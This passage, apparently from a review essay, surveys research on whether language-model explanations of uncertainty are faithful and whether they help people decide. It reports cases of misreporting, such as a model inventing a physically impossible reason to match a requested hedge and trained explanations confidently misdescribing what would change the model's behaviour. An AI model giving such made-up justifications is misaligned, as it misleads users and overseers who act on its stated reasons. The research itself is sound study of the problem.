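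The 96% doesn't show that the models gave false reasons. Before comparing the texts, Jeripity Venkata removed phrases such as "the document says" and "based on my knowledge", which are where a model would state which source it followed. Two texts about the same person will also score as similar even if they argue for opposite conclusions. The result mainly shows that most of the text was background and only a small part gave the reason for the choice. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed with its answer. In the cases Jeripity Venkata read, it gave specific facts under one prompt and stated under the other that it had no specific knowledge.

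The confidence ratings contained some information that the arguments didn't. On questions about obscure subjects, each extra point of confidence went with about 38% lower odds of following the document. Confidence also correlated weakly with whether the model had known the fact beforehand (0.134, or about 2% of the variation). Jeripity Venkata recommends that people who monitor models watch the confidence ratings more than the arguments. The ratings may help them decide when to check an answer, but don't show why the model is unsure.

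### Training models to give real reasons

A test that a computer can score can also be used to train a model. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. In the paper's illustration, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model must choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. If adding the word "secretly" before "stays late" changes the model's answer from "helpful" to "take credit", its explanation should mention that word.

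The model earned a reward of 1 if it mentioned a word that had changed its answer or left out a word that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. Half of the words inserted in the training data had changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the word would be right only half the time. The researchers then measured the correlation between whether a word changed the answer and whether the model mentioned it.

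In the first, simpler kind of training, the models learned to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a word had changed their decision. On new questions with random insertions, this raised the correlation from −0.01 to 0.54 for Llama and from 0.11 to 0.55 for Qwen. But when these models had to write an explanation, they often left out the words they had learned to detect.

Training with the reward improved the explanations. The correlation reached 0.54 for Llama and 0.40 for Qwen with random insertions. If a model mentions half of the words overall, 0.54 means it mentions about 77% of those that changed its answer and 23% of those that didn't. These figures aren't comparable with the 0.10 for evidence CLUE, because this test counts an effect only when the answer changes and uses data with equal numbers of words that did and didn't change it.

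The paper reports correlations of 0.66 for Llama and 0.61 for Qwen with planted hints. These match its figures for the simpler yes-or-no training to three decimal places, so one pair may be a reporting error.

Another problem affects all the gains from the reward. Cheah and colleagues recorded which words changed the original model's answers and kept using those records as training altered the model. They acknowledge that the scores may have risen partly because the model's decisions drifted towards the old records, not because its explanations became more honest. Recording the effects again at each step would show whether this happened.

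The skill also transferred poorly between kinds of influence. Llama, trained on random words, scored 0.18 on hints. Training on hints didn't help it with random words, and Qwen showed no similar transfer in either direction. A model that has learned to report one kind of influence may still omit others.

The reward has a more basic flaw for explaining doubt, because it counts a word as influential only if the word changes the answer. If a word lowers the model's confidence from 90% to 55% but leaves the answer unchanged, it counts as having no influence, so the model learns to leave out the causes that an explanation of uncertainty needs. Replacing "changed the answer" with "changed the entropy by more than a set amount" would fix this, although nobody in these studies has tried it.

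*Self-CTRL* (2026) proposes another target, scoring an explanation by how well an outside observer can use it to predict the model's behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* gives reason for caution, because its trained explanations helped weaker models make predictions but made stronger ones less accurate. The trained models confidently described specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but they were often wrong.

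The thesis tested whether training a model on one measure of faithfulness improves its results on others. It trained three models on two sets of questions and used six measures to compare their written reasoning before and after. Some of these measures edit the prompt or the reasoning, and gains on one of them often failed to carry over to others of that type. Training on a measure that removes knowledge from the model gave more consistent gains. A developer who claims that a model gives faithful explanations therefore needs to name the test used, preferably one that played no part in the training.

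### Does a useful reason have to be the real one?

Some researchers think an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't describe the model's computation. *From Plausible to Actionable* proposes treating explanations as arguments for people to assess. A medical system could show the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor, who can check that evidence against the patient's record. The evidence would be just as useful if the model had reached its own view in some other way. But the paper also warns that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon".

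An explanation of a model's uncertainty usually contains two claims. For example, "The model is unsure because these vitamin D studies disagree" combines the claim that the studies disagree with the claim that their disagreement caused the doubt. A reader can check the first claim by opening the studies. If they do disagree, the reader has learned something important about vitamin D, even if the model was really reacting to an odd phrase in the statement it was assessing.

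A wrong explanation for a drop in confidence can mislead people who act on it. Suppose a model gives conflicting studies as the reason for its doubt, and the reader finds a serious error in one study, discounts it and decides that the model's verdict is now safe. If an odd phrase caused the doubt instead, the reader has dismissed a warning that still applies. Similarly, a developer who responds to complaints about dark photos by collecting more of them needs to know that darkness caused the drop in confidence.

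Sometimes users test the stated reason without meaning to. If an app attributes its low confidence to poor light and the user retakes the photo in daylight, the new photo is a removal test. If confidence stays low, the light was probably not the main cause, and the app should stop asking for better photos. A user who is told that confidence dropped because two studies disagree can't run this kind of test unless the system lets them edit the evidence and rerun the model.

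If a developer can't show that an explanation gives the real reason for the drop, the message could state only what readers can check, such as "These two studies disagree", with links to both. This is nearly as useful to a fact-checker, who has to resolve the disagreement whether or not it lowered the model's confidence. But readers who see that sentence beside a low confidence score will probably assume the disagreement caused the score, and may stop looking for other problems. The message could add that the model may also be unsure for reasons the system hasn't found.

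## Do these explanations help people make better decisions?

An explanation of a model's doubt should help people accept correct outputs and question wrong ones. Researchers call accepting a wrong AI output overreliance. Warnings can cause the opposite mistake, where people reject a correct output. A message that makes people more cautious about everything will reduce overreliance even if it gives no clue about which answers are wrong, so a study has to count both mistakes. To make a better decision, people who rightly suspect an answer must also be able to find a better one.

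### Hedges and numbers alone

Researchers have tested hedges and numbers far more often than reasons. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up as they normally would. One group had no AI. The other three saw answers from a fictional search engine, half of which were wrong. Of these three groups, one saw no hedges, one saw a first-person hedge, such as "I'm not sure, but", on half of the answers, and one saw an impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", equally often.

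First-person hedges made people less confident in the system and less likely to agree with it. People who saw them also submitted more correct answers than people who saw no hedges, and an exploratory analysis attributed the improvement to less overreliance. Impersonal hedges had similar but weaker effects that weren't statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of hedge could still be due to chance, so these results don't prove that first-person wording works better.

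Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They probably helped because the system was right only half the time, no better than a coin toss. Someone who can find the right answer 70% of the time without help loses nothing by ignoring this system, but would lose 25 percentage points of accuracy by ignoring one that is right 95% of the time. Random hedges on a much more accurate model could therefore make decisions worse.

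The wording of an AI's confidence strongly affects whether people rely on its answer. In a simulated trivia task in *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% of those that began "I'm pretty confident it's". All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase. With so few responses, the true figure for "pretty sure" could be from about 34% to 70%, but the gap between 4% and 84% is far too large to be due to chance.

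If models don't hedge, people have to infer confidence from the rest of the text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well people do this. The researchers showed 122 participants questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's confidence, taken from its probabilities, which participants never saw. The table shows how often a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one, where 50% is chance.

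| Model | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.1% | 58.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 74.6% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4o | 78.1% | 59.2% |

In a second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers told the models to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. Readers were more confident when the wording sounded surer. The researchers then kept only the responses where the wording happened to match the model's own confidence. In that subset, readers were better at judging which answers were right, and their confidence was closer to the models' accuracy. No group of participants saw only matched wording, so this result is a simulation.

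Judging the model more accurately didn't lead participants to better answers. On the multiple-choice questions, they also had to choose an answer themselves, and they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. They had no specialist knowledge, so knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help them choose a better one. Giving them a reason for the doubt could help if they could learn from it what to look up.

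Confidence scores can also make people too sure of themselves. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people answered questions, saw a language model's answers and then answered again. Some also saw the model's confidence.

| What people saw | Their accuracy | Their confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Rose from 63.0% to 69.0% | Rose from 66.7% to 77.7% |
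| Answer and model's confidence | Rose from 62.4% to 69.9% | Rose from 68.5% to 84.5% |

Accuracy rose by about the same amount whether people saw the model's confidence or only its answer. But those who saw the confidence overestimated their own accuracy by 14.6 percentage points, compared with 8.7 for those who saw only the answer. If a model is overconfident, showing its confidence can make users overconfident too.

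Newer experiments have found little benefit from confidence signals. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* adapted Kim and colleagues' design, giving 192 people eight medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong. One group saw no sign of uncertainty, and another saw a single score for each answer. A third saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, with a score for each argument, and the last saw the word-by-word shading described earlier. None of the displays reliably improved people's accuracy. The researchers suggest that the questions may have been too hard. With only about 48 people in each group, the experiment could also easily have missed a modest improvement.

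In the largest experiment, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026, *When Should I Trust This?*) showed 5,151 US adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood-pressure drug. Participants rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 on a five-point scale when it came with a high-confidence signal and 3.62 when it came with a low-confidence one. Whether the answer was right made the same small difference to the ratings, even though one wrong answer recommended watering a snake plant every day. After learning whether the answer was right, participants lost more trust in a chatbot that had given a wrong answer with high confidence. They had no decision to make, so the ratings don't show what they would have done with the answer.

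### Adding a reason to the number

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein interviewed professional fact-checkers for *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what automated tools should explain. They needed more than a score. They needed explanations that trace how the model reached its verdict, refer to specific evidence, and point out uncertainty and missing information.

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations of this kind on 208 non-experts. Each person saw eight claims from fact-checking websites, along with an AI system's verdict on each claim and its certainty as a percentage. Half of the verdicts were right. Participants could click to open the two documents behind each verdict, and had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

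One group of 70 also read an explanation of the system's uncertainty, generated by evidence CLUE, the method that traces uncertainty to agreements and conflicts in the evidence. A second group of 69 read an explanation of the verdict. The remaining 69 got no explanation, only a sentence restating the verdict and the percentage. Because everyone saw the percentage, the experiment shows what an explanation adds to it.

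| | Doubt explained | Verdict explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the verdict when it was right | 71% | 76% | 73% |
| Used the verdict when it was wrong | 32% | 39% | 36% |
| Opened all the evidence | 55% | 57% | 83% |
| Rated helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.80 | 3.88 | 3.32 |

The type of explanation had no significant effect on how often people used the verdict. People who read explanations of doubt had the lowest rate of overreliance, but they also used slightly fewer of the correct verdicts. The gap between the first two rows, which measures how well each group told right verdicts from wrong ones, was 39 percentage points with explanations of doubt and 37 in both other groups. So if explanations of doubt had any effect, it was mostly to make people a little more cautious overall.

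The explanations may still have a modest benefit. Each group made about 280 decisions about wrong verdicts. Even if those decisions were all independent, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about eight percentage points. The true effect on overreliance could be anything from a ten-point reduction to a small increase.

People rated both kinds of explanation as significantly more helpful than no explanation, and neither kind was rated higher than the other. But explanations of doubt were meant for cases where the system's certainty was low, and people who read them found them less useful in those cases than when certainty was high (4.81 against 5.15 out of 7).

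Some participants found the explanations of doubt hard to follow, and one called the AI "very contradictory and confused" on some claims. In one example from the study, the explanation used the same headline as evidence both for and against a claim. The claim was that a windmill could spin until it falls apart without generating the energy it took to build, and the system judged it false with 31% certainty. The explanation first cited the headline, which stated that a professor had not said this about windmills, as contradicting the claim and so raising the system's certainty. It then cited a fragment of the headline, "will 'never generate' the energy invested", as agreeing with the claim and lowering the certainty.

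This explanation may describe how the model reacted to the words, since a language model can respond to a phrase it has seen in the claim, whatever the rest of the sentence means. But a reader who wants to know whether to believe the verdict learns only that one headline counts both for and against the claim. The percentage doesn't help much either, because it comes from the model's entropy, and a reader could easily take 31% certainty that the claim is false to mean a 69% chance that it is true.

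The researchers had also lightly edited the explanations, making their lengths and layouts consistent and adding any passages or certainty score that an explanation should have discussed but didn't. Evidence CLUE often leaves out such passages, as its own tests showed. The participants therefore read somewhat better explanations than the method produces by itself, and still didn't make significantly better decisions.

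Easy access to the evidence may have left little for the explanations to add. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least some of it, and people reported using it in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information. In an early trial, participants focused so much on the evidence that they ignored the AI's output, so the researchers added the time limit and asked them whether to use the AI's verdict instead of whether the claim was true. Explanations might matter more in an app that doesn't show its evidence, though its users would also find it harder to notice a bad explanation.

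### Telling people where to look first

Long answers raise a different problem, because people can't check every sentence. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) watched 12 regular users of language models read biographies and explanations of historical events and scientific ideas. (Their interface is unrelated to the U-Space readout, which its creators also call U-Lens.) The readers doubted single words, whole passages and sometimes the connection between two sentences. They were suspicious of exact dates, vague wording and details that seemed inconsistent, but often couldn't tell whether a detail was worth checking.

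Users wanted to know why a statement might be wrong, and needed background when a subject was unfamiliar. They preferred to check dates and names with a web search, and to ask the model again when an explanation was vague. They didn't want all of this at once, and several asked for the most doubtful points first, with more detail on request.

The U-Lens interface follows these preferences. It highlights doubtful passages in the answer and lists them by priority. Clicking a passage opens a card that describes what might be wrong and suggests a next step, such as a web search or a follow-up question. Users can set how much detail they see and how doubtful a passage must be to appear in the list.

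The system uses signals recorded while the model wrote each passage to estimate the chance that the passage is unsupported, and it ranks most passages by that estimate. A language model then writes the explanation, for example that two locations may have been confused. The explanation is a guess about what is wrong with the text, and Mei and colleagues didn't test whether it matches what made the model unsure.

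In the main study, 18 people each checked two long answers as if preparing them for a teammate, with a limit of five checks per answer. They used U-Lens for one answer, and for the other they saw only a label of low, medium or high support beside each sentence. The last column of the table shows each difference divided by the pooled standard deviation. By a common convention, 0.8 or more is a large effect.

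| Measure | U-Lens | Labels only | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes | 0.9 |
| Checks wasted on text with no error (out of 5) | 0.13 | 1.75 | 1.5 |
| Correct judgements about the checked text | 72.5% | 62.5% | 0.4, not significant |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate (out of 5) | 3.59 | 2.75 | 0.6 |
| Quality of the reasons given for each judgement (out of 5) | 4.29 | 4.08 | 0.4, not significant |
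| Mental demand (out of 7) | 3.94 | 5.56 | 1.4 |

These estimates are rough. Some of the averages, such as 1.75 wasted checks, are impossible with 18 people but possible with 16, so some results probably leave out two participants. The answers came from a small model, Qwen3-8B, and the researchers avoided texts that were nearly free of errors, which made it easier for participants to avoid wasted checks.

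U-Lens differed from the labels in at least three ways: it picked out and ranked specific passages, gave reasons, and suggested actions. The study can't measure their effects separately, but the largest effect, on wasted checks, most likely comes from the selection and ranking. Sixteen of the 18 participants said they used the list, scores or highlights to decide where to look first. With the labels, people had to choose among many marked sentences themselves.

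The evidence that the explanations help comes mostly from what participants said about them. Seventeen said the cards helped them see what was at issue, and nine said the cards changed or increased their suspicion. One had read a sentence and noticed no problem until they saw the card. But neither the accuracy of participants' judgements nor the quality of their written reasons improved significantly, though good explanations should affect these measures most.

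Participants chose the main suggested action in 43 of 90 checks, so many preferred their own methods. The suggestions may still have saved time. After choosing an action, participants took an average of 159 seconds to record a judgement with U-Lens and 211 with the labels. Ten participants said U-Lens helped them decide what to ask a model or look for on a web page. A narrower passage would also have made the search quicker, so the suggestions can't account for all of the time saved.

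### Reasons that reassure

Giving a reason for doubt can make an answer seem more trustworthy. In the second experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, longer explanations made people more confident in the model's answers but no better at telling which answers were right. On the measure in the earlier table, people scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with a bare statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". The long explanations often included reasons for the doubt, but people seem to have reacted partly to the amount of text.

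Some of those reasons were wrong. In one question, a cart hits another and sticks to it. The model correctly answered that the carts then have the same velocity. When instructed to sound unsure, it wrote that they might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. The model had made up a reason to fit the hedge. A user who knew little physics might have rejected the correct answer because of that reason, or might have thought well of the model for being cautious.

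People also read more into confidence signals than developers intend. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight chatbot users. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked its answer, which would make further checking unnecessary. Another saw low confidence as a sign that the company was trying to be honest. If warnings make a system seem honest, people may become less careful about answers without warnings.

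Earlier studies had similar results. The egRUE explanations sometimes made experts more confident in wrong answers, and in experiments by Le and colleagues, explanations of confidence increased trust. The word-by-word shading in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* made people agree with the AI more often, perhaps because a few red words made the rest of the answer look reliable.

### Reasons that replace checking

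*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* tested several displays of uncertainty. The closest to an explanation of doubt was a diagram of arguments that showed which steps in the reasoning were weak. People who saw it did fewer web searches and checked fewer of the links. They didn't agree with the AI more often, but they became less confident in their own answers. They seem to have studied the diagram instead of outside sources, which meant checking the model's answer against more of its own output, since it wrote both the arguments and their scores.

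People in the fact-checking experiment by Warren and colleagues also opened less of the evidence when they had an explanation. This isn't necessarily bad, because both kinds of explanation quoted or summarised the documents, so people may have learned enough without opening them. Overreliance did not increase significantly, and some people used the explanations to find flaws in the AI's logic. Opening less of the evidence would be riskier with unedited explanations, because evidence CLUE sometimes reports a conflict that doesn't exist, and people can discover that only by opening the documents.

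Trust may affect what people check. Participants who trusted the system more tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less, although both correlations were weak. An explanation may therefore have the most influence on the people least likely to notice if it is wrong.

A warning can also prompt more checking. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), people compared cars using a search tool that listed a very small cargo space for a large SUV because it used the figure with the seats up. Few people questioned the number without a warning, but they were much more likely to ask a follow-up question when the tool coloured it to show low confidence. The warning applied to a single number, which people could question by typing another query, whereas the diagram of arguments gave people much more to read before they looked anywhere else.

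The effort of checking matters too. Warren and colleagues report that only about 7% of people in Kim and colleagues' medical experiment clicked on the sources, which were links to other websites. In the fact-checking experiment, where the evidence opened on the same page, 64% opened all of it. The tasks differed, so the layout may not explain the whole gap. Still, a message that advises people to check the evidence will probably work better if the relevant passage is one click away.

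U-Lens makes checking easier but also narrows what people check. One participant said of an error in an unmarked sentence that "there is no way I would verify that sentence". Six worried that jumping between marked passages gave them a fragmented understanding of the text. Another participant said that U-Lens could add work when there was no hurry, because they would also check whether it had missed anything. The study's count of wasted checks doesn't include errors in passages that nobody checked.

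### Too many warnings

Most chatbots already show a general warning that they can make mistakes, and people still accept wrong answers. Specific reasons for a drop in confidence can work better only if they appear rarely enough that people read them. Eight of the 18 people who used U-Lens said its cards contained too much information or were repetitive, and one stopped reading when there was too much.

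Warnings could become less reliable as models improve. Suppose a system marks 80% of the wrong statements in a text and 10% of the right ones. If 30 of 100 statements are wrong, it marks 24 wrong statements and 7 right ones, so 77% of its warnings are justified. If a newer model makes only 3 errors in 100 statements, the same system marks 2 or 3 wrong statements and about 10 right ones, so only about 20% of its warnings are justified. Users who check the marked statements will usually find nothing wrong and may stop checking, even though the system still marks 80% of the errors.

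Raising the threshold for a warning reduces false alarms but leaves more errors unflagged. The right balance depends on how much harm an error would do. A doctor may accept four false alarms for each wrong dose caught, but someone reading about houseplants probably won't accept that many for each error caught. The experiments here provide little evidence of how long people will tolerate false alarms, because participants saw at most a few dozen answers in one sitting. People who use a chatbot every day may see that many warnings in a week.
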